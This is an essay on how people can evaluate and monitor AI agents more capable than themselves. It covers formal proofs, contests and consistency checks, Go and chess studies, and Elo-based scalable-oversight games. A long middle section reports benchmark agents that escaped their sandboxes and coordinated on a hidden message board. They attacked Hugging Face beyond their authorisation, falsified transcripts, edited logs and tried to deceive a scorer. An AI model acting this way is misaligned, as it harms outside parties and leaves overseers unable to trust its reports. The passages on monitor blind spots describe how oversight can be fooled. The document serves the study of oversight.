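In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of them include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Experts would have to read those manuscripts, and if each took 20 hours, a hundred would take 2,000 hours. Even if every result is correct, calculating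 the model's success rate requires knowing how many problems it attempted.

Lean reduces the need for experts because a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Anyone relying on the result has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the proof. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the long version and about five weeks to read the short one, but the program can check either without anyone reading it.

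This makes formal proof unusually well suited to superintelligent agents. The checker can be a simple program, and its result doesn't depend on whether the agent is trustworthy or knew it was being tested. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. For example, a theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 10 and less than 5 is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

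Programmers can use the same method on software. An agent could prove that the billing program never charges a customer twice for the same day, but the program might still charge the wrong customer if nobody included a rule against that in the statement to be proved. The proof also doesn't show what else the agent did while writing it.

### Contests between agents

Two agents can compete even when no person could beat either of them. The rules of a game such as chess determine the winner, so the referee needs no skill. In programming, one agent could plant a bug in a program and another could search for it. The evaluator would know where the bug was and could score the search automatically.

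Contests measure relative strength. If two evenly matched agents improve equally, each will still win half of its games against the other, so evaluators need to keep older versions as opponents to measure progress. Once the new agent beats an old version every time, games against that version can't show further progress, and evaluators have to find a stronger opponent. Results can also be circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single ranking can represent. A later section covers contest-based ratings of AI overseers.

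An agent that always wins may still have a weakness that none of its opponents can exploit. In the programming contest, the searcher shows only that it can find the kinds of faults the other agent knows how to plant. If both agents come from the same model, they are likely to overlook the same things.

### Checking answers against each other

Sometimes an evaluator can show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a system gives a 60% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates this year and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more. Similarly, the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one.

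Such checks need no human baseline, and evaluators can generate thousands of linked questions automatically. They can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a report lists two options, and see whether the system's recommendation changes.

These consistency checks can reveal errors, but a system can pass all of them and still be wrong. If it gives a 90% chance that rates will rise and a 10% chance that they won't, the answers are consistent even if a rise is very unlikely. An agent that wants to mislead people has good reason to be consistent, and one that recognises linked questions can adjust its answers to match. Evaluators can make this harder by asking the questions of separate copies that share no memory, but the copies would still share any false belief the model has, and perhaps any dishonest strategy.

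### Advice that nobody can check cheaply

Strategy and policy advice is the hardest kind of work to score, mainly because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a government follows an agent's advice on interest rates and the economy grows, it might have grown faster without the advice. The effects may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about whether they were good. Lee (2026) similarly points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in ordinary workplaces might not agree on whether someone did a finished task well.

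Even with a clear definition of success, evidence would build up slowly. Under the usual statistical standards, an evaluator needs about 200 decisions with known results to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. A government that made ten comparable decisions a year would need 20 years, and developers would have replaced the model many times by then.

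Evaluators can ask experts to score an agent's advice immediately, as METR's staff did with the evaluations that models proposed. The staff's scores are credible because they know more about evaluations than the models do. If an agent became much better than its judges, the judges might reject a good proposal because they didn't understand it, or approve a bad one because it sounded convincing.

Some parts of an agent's advice are easier to check than others. If an agent recommends a new tax, an evaluator can check its arithmetic and sources immediately, and its forecast of next year's revenue after that year ends. A good record on short-term forecasts would give people some reason to trust the agent's longer-term ones. But that record would be weak evidence if the agent could predict which forecasts people would check, because it could be accurate on those and misleading on the rest.

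## Reconstructing what many agents did

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with OpenAI running a benchmark called ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

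*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the secret string for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how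 it worked.

### Who noticed, and when

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier occasions when staff or monitoring software noticed something:

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet | No response described |
| June 27 | ExploitGym agents were causing unusual network activity and using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
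| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, made fixes and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Someone or something was misusing OpenAI's internal systems | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Its monitoring software raised alarms, and responders identified the agents' message board on June 27. OpenAI says the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. When OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, it erased the agents' messages. By July 8, agents in the new tests had built another message board.

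Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack itself. It shut the agents out on July 13 and had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, which was nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The agent identifiers described earlier would probably not have helped, because the agents were using other people's accounts.

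A company under attack can log every action that reaches its servers and still be unable to see that hundreds of agents are dividing the work. Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's account and who described "the agent" as fairly cautious and intent on mapping out what it could do. OpenAI did not disclose the message board until August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

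### Getting a complete set of records

OpenAI initially invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July. They started with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more and a copy of the message board. The board contained 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, so the investigators didn't know how much of the activity they were missing.

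On a second visit, on August 5 and 6, they measured this by drawing random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. If the investigation had ended there, it would have relied on less than a third of the evidence, selected by the company whose agents were under investigation.

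OpenAI invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. They included every ExploitGym run by the two models involved, between July 7 and 13, that mentioned the message board's location. With the earlier ones, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' full written reasoning. They repeated their test on 100 random messages. For 93, they found the exact action that produced the message, and for six more they identified the likely author. Since they missed only one, more than 95% of all the messages probably came from agents in the dataset.

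Some of these transcripts had gaps, because they broke off early or because an agent's environment had reset to an earlier state and wiped its recent history. Two of the 100 messages came from one agent that had been through such a reset. It later noticed messages in its own name and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. Allowing for these gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their test could not measure communication elsewhere, and agents also exchanged files through outside services, though probably much less often.

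The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, which made it hard to tell which agents had influenced which others. The investigators found the steps where an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, for example, they would date step 60 to 10:10. To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to cluster, so most tests were easy, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

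### Reading with GPT-5.6 Sol

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 of them would take one person about 65,000 hours to read. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI eventually let them run at up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the same amount of text would take just over three minutes. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

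They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Each search had three steps:

1. Sol read every transcript in sections, picked out relevant entries, explained them and scored their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent, also based on Sol, read the highest-scoring entries and some random ones, returned to parts of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.
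3. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages would take about 33 hours, a large part of six days on site. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they had no time to read much of the output from several searches and often had to defer to the agents. Spot checks were difficult because a message such as "GO_CURRENT_OS1811_MARB_SACRIFICE" means little without context.

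They could measure how often the method got facts right, such as the time of an action or the author of a message. They had no such measure for questions like whether an agent had meant to deceive someone, and Sol made some of its worst mistakes on these.

### How the AI reader went wrong

Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

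The analysis agents also made simpler errors. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

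The investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, although they caught no specific lie. Sol agents had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation, and the investigators worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage Sol to do the same. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objects that this method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together.

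The objection is sound, but it applies more to the investigators' judgements about deception than to their timeline, much of which they could check against the board. A model from another developer would have been more independent. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential records, and that model might also have been lenient for other reasons.

### Falsified records

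Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These transcripts give false results for some commands. One shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

Every case they found was a small, obvious test like this one. More ambitious falsification would be harder to detect, and their searches missed even some crude cases. An early search for deception found none of the falsified results, and a later search specifically for tampering missed several, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

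Wijk and colleagues argue that extensive falsification is unlikely, because there is a large gap between a crude test and tampering that leaves no trace, and they would have expected to see some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable for agents that developed their methods step by step and discussed them on a shared board. But an agent skilled enough to tamper without a trace on its first try would leave no intermediate attempts.

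Agents also tried to remove evidence of past cheating by editing the log files they could reach. These edits did not change the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had produced them. Most of the agents understood this, but some tried anyway. A system-level record outside the agents' reach, as described earlier, would also have let the investigators check the falsified results against it.

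### Motives in the written reasoning

The transcripts still revealed a great deal about why the agents acted. The investigators had Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
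| Obtain shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and the two motives are often hard to separate. Still, the labels suggest a different main goal from the one The Decoder reported in July, which was stealing test solutions. The motive would have been hard to determine from Hugging Face's logs, since an agent might download the same files for either reason.

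The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few held back. One agent declined to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

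This evidence exists because the agents planned to tamper with the record of their actions but showed no interest in tampering with their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that models may have learned that scorers ignore the chain of thought, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might have left much less of it in the transcripts.

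A monitor reading the reasoning in real time could probably have raised an alarm on July 8. OpenAI says safeguards it uses in its products but left out of these tests would have detected the incident. The investigators were not asked to verify this.

### What one agent's trace leaves out

An analyst who read only one agent's complete trace would have seen that it exchanged messages, but not who was behind them. Much of the work on deceiving the scorer came from one coordinator. It had inherited notes from the board's founder, which had the same task but less budget left. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Those agents passed parts of the work on to others, whose transcripts might name only the agent directly above them.

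The investigators traced these chains for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200.

An agent's own account of influence can also be wrong. The board's founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when many of them had copied it. In another case, two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first. A third agent looked at an existing mailbox and decided to follow the convention. The three mailboxes looked much the same on the board, so the investigators could distinguish copying from independent invention only by finding out what each agent had read beforehand.

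Shared vocabulary causes a similar problem. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the secret string by illegitimate means, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. Someone reading only one transcript might think an attacker had corrupted the agent's data. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

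Division of labour can make a deliberate act look like an accident. Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One agent announced such an experiment, and then its transcript stops. Messages from other agents show that they waited ten minutes, concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. An operator who had only that agent's transcript might record the ending as a crash.

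An agent's influence can continue after it stops running. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The two groups exchanged no direct messages.

### What a tool for groups would display

The trace trees described earlier link each agent to the one that started it. They would show these 1,200 agents as separate trees, because OpenAI started each one independently. A tool for observing groups would need to link every message to the agent that wrote it, the agents that read it, and whatever those readers did differently as a result. It would also need to show how assignments passed from agent to agent, when a new term or method first appeared, and which agents adopted it.

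Since 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs, such a tool can't draw every connection. The investigators had Sol score each message from 1 to 5 for how much it changed the behaviour of an agent that read it, then squared the score. A message that redirected an agent's work therefore counted 25 times as much as one that barely mattered. This makes the important messages stand out, but it also makes the picture depend on Sol's judgement.

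The display would have to show uncertainty about identity as well. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The display should also show falsified results and gaps in the transcripts, so that a viewer doesn't mistake missing data for inactivity.

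Parts of such a tool exist. The online version of the report by Wijk and colleagues has an interactive chart with one line per agent, coloured to show when the agent found the board, first posted and joined the attack. Another figure shows the tree of assignments for the 30 sampled agents. AgentSeer, described earlier, draws graphs of agents, tools and memories automatically, but it was built for systems whose components the developer knows in advance.

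The investigators made their charts after the event, with weeks of preparation and a known message board to start from. An operator watching live would first have to discover that agents were using a package server to exchange messages. The operator could start by looking for agents that write to any location that other agents read, whatever its official purpose. Many legitimate systems share files this way, so the false alarm rate could be high.

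### Root causes, and the limits OpenAI set

METR had published its own proposals on July 28, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

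METR's proposed investigations would cover what the agents did and why, including whether they deceived people, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, for instance by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The August investigation met only some of its conditions:

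| What METR proposes | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
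| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way again. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage extended and how OpenAI had responded. The investigators also did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings.

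OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but they say they worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission will always face some of this pressure, which is a good argument for legally requiring companies to give access for the most serious incidents.

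The limits matter most for finding the root cause, because OpenAI's account suggests where to look. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training happened while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, which they had been using since May. If agents that used the board completed more of their training tasks, the training would have strengthened the habit of using it. Investigators could test this by searching the training transcripts for use of the board and comparing the rewards of agents that did and didn't use it.

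## Whether the tools would work on an agent beyond human ability

The investigators who reconstructed the July attack could follow the agents' actions because human hackers use similar methods. An agent beyond human ability might act on ideas that no person has had. Programs that play chess and Go already do this in one narrow field, so researchers can use them to test whether people can find and learn such ideas.

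### Unknown chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. For each position, its neural network estimates the chances of winning and how promising each move is. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers can accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero learned chess without any human games.

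Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, as people who use probes also do. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. If its search prefers one line of play to another, some concept may be stronger in the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for weights v that give the preferred line a higher score at every step t:

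v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot stands for a weighted sum like the one a probe calculates. Suppose a layer has three activations. After the first move they are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) in the rejected one, and after the second they are (2, 0, 5) and (1, 3, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) meet the condition because the preferred line scores higher after both moves, 3 to 1 and then 2 to 1. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail after the first move, when the preferred line scores 2 and the rejected one 4. If several sets of weights work, the method favours one that uses few activations.

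This produced many directions that were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

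The other filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the activation patterns that human games produce, and separately from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstructed it more accurately, which removed 27.1% of the directions left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

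### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
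|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, which doesn't match its own counts.

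Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, and some of the new puzzles may simply have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned from the lesson to look for strange moves in general, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

One puzzle shows what learning a concept involved. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses. On the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

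The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster could apply the idea somewhat better after the lesson, but nobody could define it. An auditor who found such a direction in an agent's network might learn to recognise when it was active without being able to write down what it meant.

The most encouraging part for oversight is that the researchers didn't need to know in advance what they were looking for. But their filters kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the results with grandmasters are not evidence about the concepts they discarded. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the puzzles.

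A study of another chess network found less overlap with human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The probes had to choose between two positions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18.

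Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers become alien as it optimises for winning. That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. The later layers have to select a move, and by then the network may no longer need to represent who controls the centre. It may also still represent the concept in a form that these probes can't detect. Schut and colleagues also focused on late layers, because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations there than human games did. If language models are similar, an auditor who relies on human concepts would have the most trouble close to the point where the model chooses its action.

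### Weaknesses that strong play did not reveal

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, also learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, to test whether millions of games of self-play had exposed every serious weakness. The second program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to evaluate any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights.

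Training the attacker took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo explored 10 million positions before each move. Yet the attacker loses to most amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo then lets it capture. Human experts learned the trick and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

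KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the retrained program. After another round of retraining, another version won 56%, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than is needed to beat people. Humans can easily handle the shapes involved correctly.

Excellent average results therefore don't show that a superhuman monitor is reliable. It may have a blind spot that even its developers don't know about, and an agent could find it by trial and error if it learned how the monitor responds. An agent might plausibly attempt this, since the agents in the July attack spent days trying to learn how an imagined scorer worked.

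The same result also gives overseers some hope, because a much weaker program found a fault in a much stronger one. It could play the same opponent any number of times, and every win showed that its attack had worked. Developers can likewise run a copy of an agent thousands of times and reset it after each attempt. But they need a sign of failure as clear as a lost game, and they don't get one when an agent quietly plants a security hole.

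### How far a board game resembles an agent's work

In a board game like chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change and anyone can tell who won. A grandmaster who doesn't understand one of AlphaZero's moves can play on from it and see whether the position improves. But if an agent proposes an unfamiliar change to a bank's encryption, testing it may show that it works and is fast, but not whether it lets attackers in.

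AlphaZero also has no reason to hide anything from researchers, whereas some language models recognise tests and can partly control what appears in their reasoning. Methods that work on AlphaZero might therefore fail on an agent that tried to defeat them.

Language models are easier to study than AlphaZero in other ways. They learn human concepts from human writing, and they can answer questions about their work. AlphaZero had neither advantage, yet people still found human ideas in it and learned a few new ones. The chess results are therefore decent evidence that people can understand at least some ideas beyond present human knowledge, but very weak evidence about an agent that doesn't want people to understand it.

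### Rating overseers against the agents they watch

Chess players use Elo ratings to express differences in strength. If an opponent's rating is d points higher than yours, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This is 50% if the ratings are equal, 1/11 (about 9%) if the opponent is 400 points stronger, and 1/101 (about 1%) if the opponent is 800 points stronger.

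*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies such ratings to oversight, treating it as a game between a Guard and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones. The team had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate rating for each role. As a rough measure of general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and compared the role ratings with these.

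They expected skill at a game to be flat at low ability, rise in a straight line, and flatten again once a player has mastered the game. A counting game illustrates the last stage. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because the opponent must then move to 17, 18, 19 or 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe totals. Once a player knows this, greater intelligence doesn't help, and the models' results in this game did level off.

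Here are the four oversight games, with the estimated chance that a Guard succeeds against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher:

| Game | Houdini's aim | Guard's task | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate the villagers while posing as one of them | Find the impostor by discussion and vote, as one of five villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, with a second debater arguing the other side | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
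| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests | Detect it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a simulated story | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped Guards but made little difference to Houdinis. In Mafia, both sides improved with ability, and Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the only game in which greater ability helped Houdinis more than Guards.

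These percentages come from extending fitted lines. The models' general ratings ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it.

Extending the line seems especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because a working backdoor was harder to detect. A Houdini can't improve this way once all its backdoors work, so 10% may be too pessimistic for this version of the game. But these backdoors had to fit into one short program and were often obvious to people, so real ones might be much harder to find.

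In all four games, the deceptive models were following a prompt to deceive. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, but writing a good escape story is very different from escaping. The study's main contribution is a way to measure how oversight changes with ability, and its percentages shouldn't guide a decision about a real agent.

### Chains of overseers

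A Guard that can't oversee a much more capable model might be able to oversee a slightly more capable one. Once people trust that model, it can oversee the next, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each step's chance of success.

Let g be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the number of points by which a Guard outrates an equally capable Houdini in the game. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the chance of success is

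p = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n

The results for a gap of 800 points are very different in an even game (a = 0) and in one that strongly favours Guards (a = 800):

| Steps | Gap per step | Success in an even game | Success when the game favours Guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 87% |

When the game favours Guards, smaller steps raise the chance of success at first, until the added risk of a step failing outweighs the benefit. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in an even game, because each extra step only adds another chance to fail. They found that more steps help with larger gaps in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from ability. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and a single step was best beyond it. The success rates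 given earlier for a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps, so a chain can't improve them.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, but Guards, like the paired monitors described earlier, may share blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool the next. A dishonest model that gets through one step unnoticed becomes the Guard for the next, and it might deliberately approve a dishonest successor. No one would notice the failure, and none of the later approvals could be trusted.

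A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure causes a permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control would drop below half after seven generations (0.9⁷ is about 48%), or three and a half years at two generations a year.

### Arguments that monitoring is impossible

Some researchers argue that such experiments are irrelevant because nobody can reliably monitor or control an advanced AI system. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that observers can't accurately predict certain capabilities before a system shows them, because AI systems are complex, human comprehension is limited and new abilities tend to appear unexpectedly.

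This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and recent experience gives it some support. UK AISI's researchers, for example, found that some properties they rely on for monitoring had weakened faster than they expected. The argument is a serious concern for anyone who plans to add safeguards only when a dangerous ability is about to appear. It matters less for a log or a monitor that reacts to an agent's actions, because neither depends on predicting what the agent will be able to do next year.

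In an earlier paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. But safety engineers rarely promise complete control of anything. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, which still allows some deaths. The comparison is limited because investigators can learn from a plane crash and improve the next plane, but people might not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligent agent.

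### What undecidability rules out

The most formal version of the argument comes from the theory of computation. Under Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no program can correctly answer a given question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Suppose a company had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever upload a user's login keys. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P ever finishes could write a new program that runs P in a sealed environment and then uploads the keys. The new program would upload the keys only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any program finishes.

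Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the result is that it will finish and finishing if the result is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

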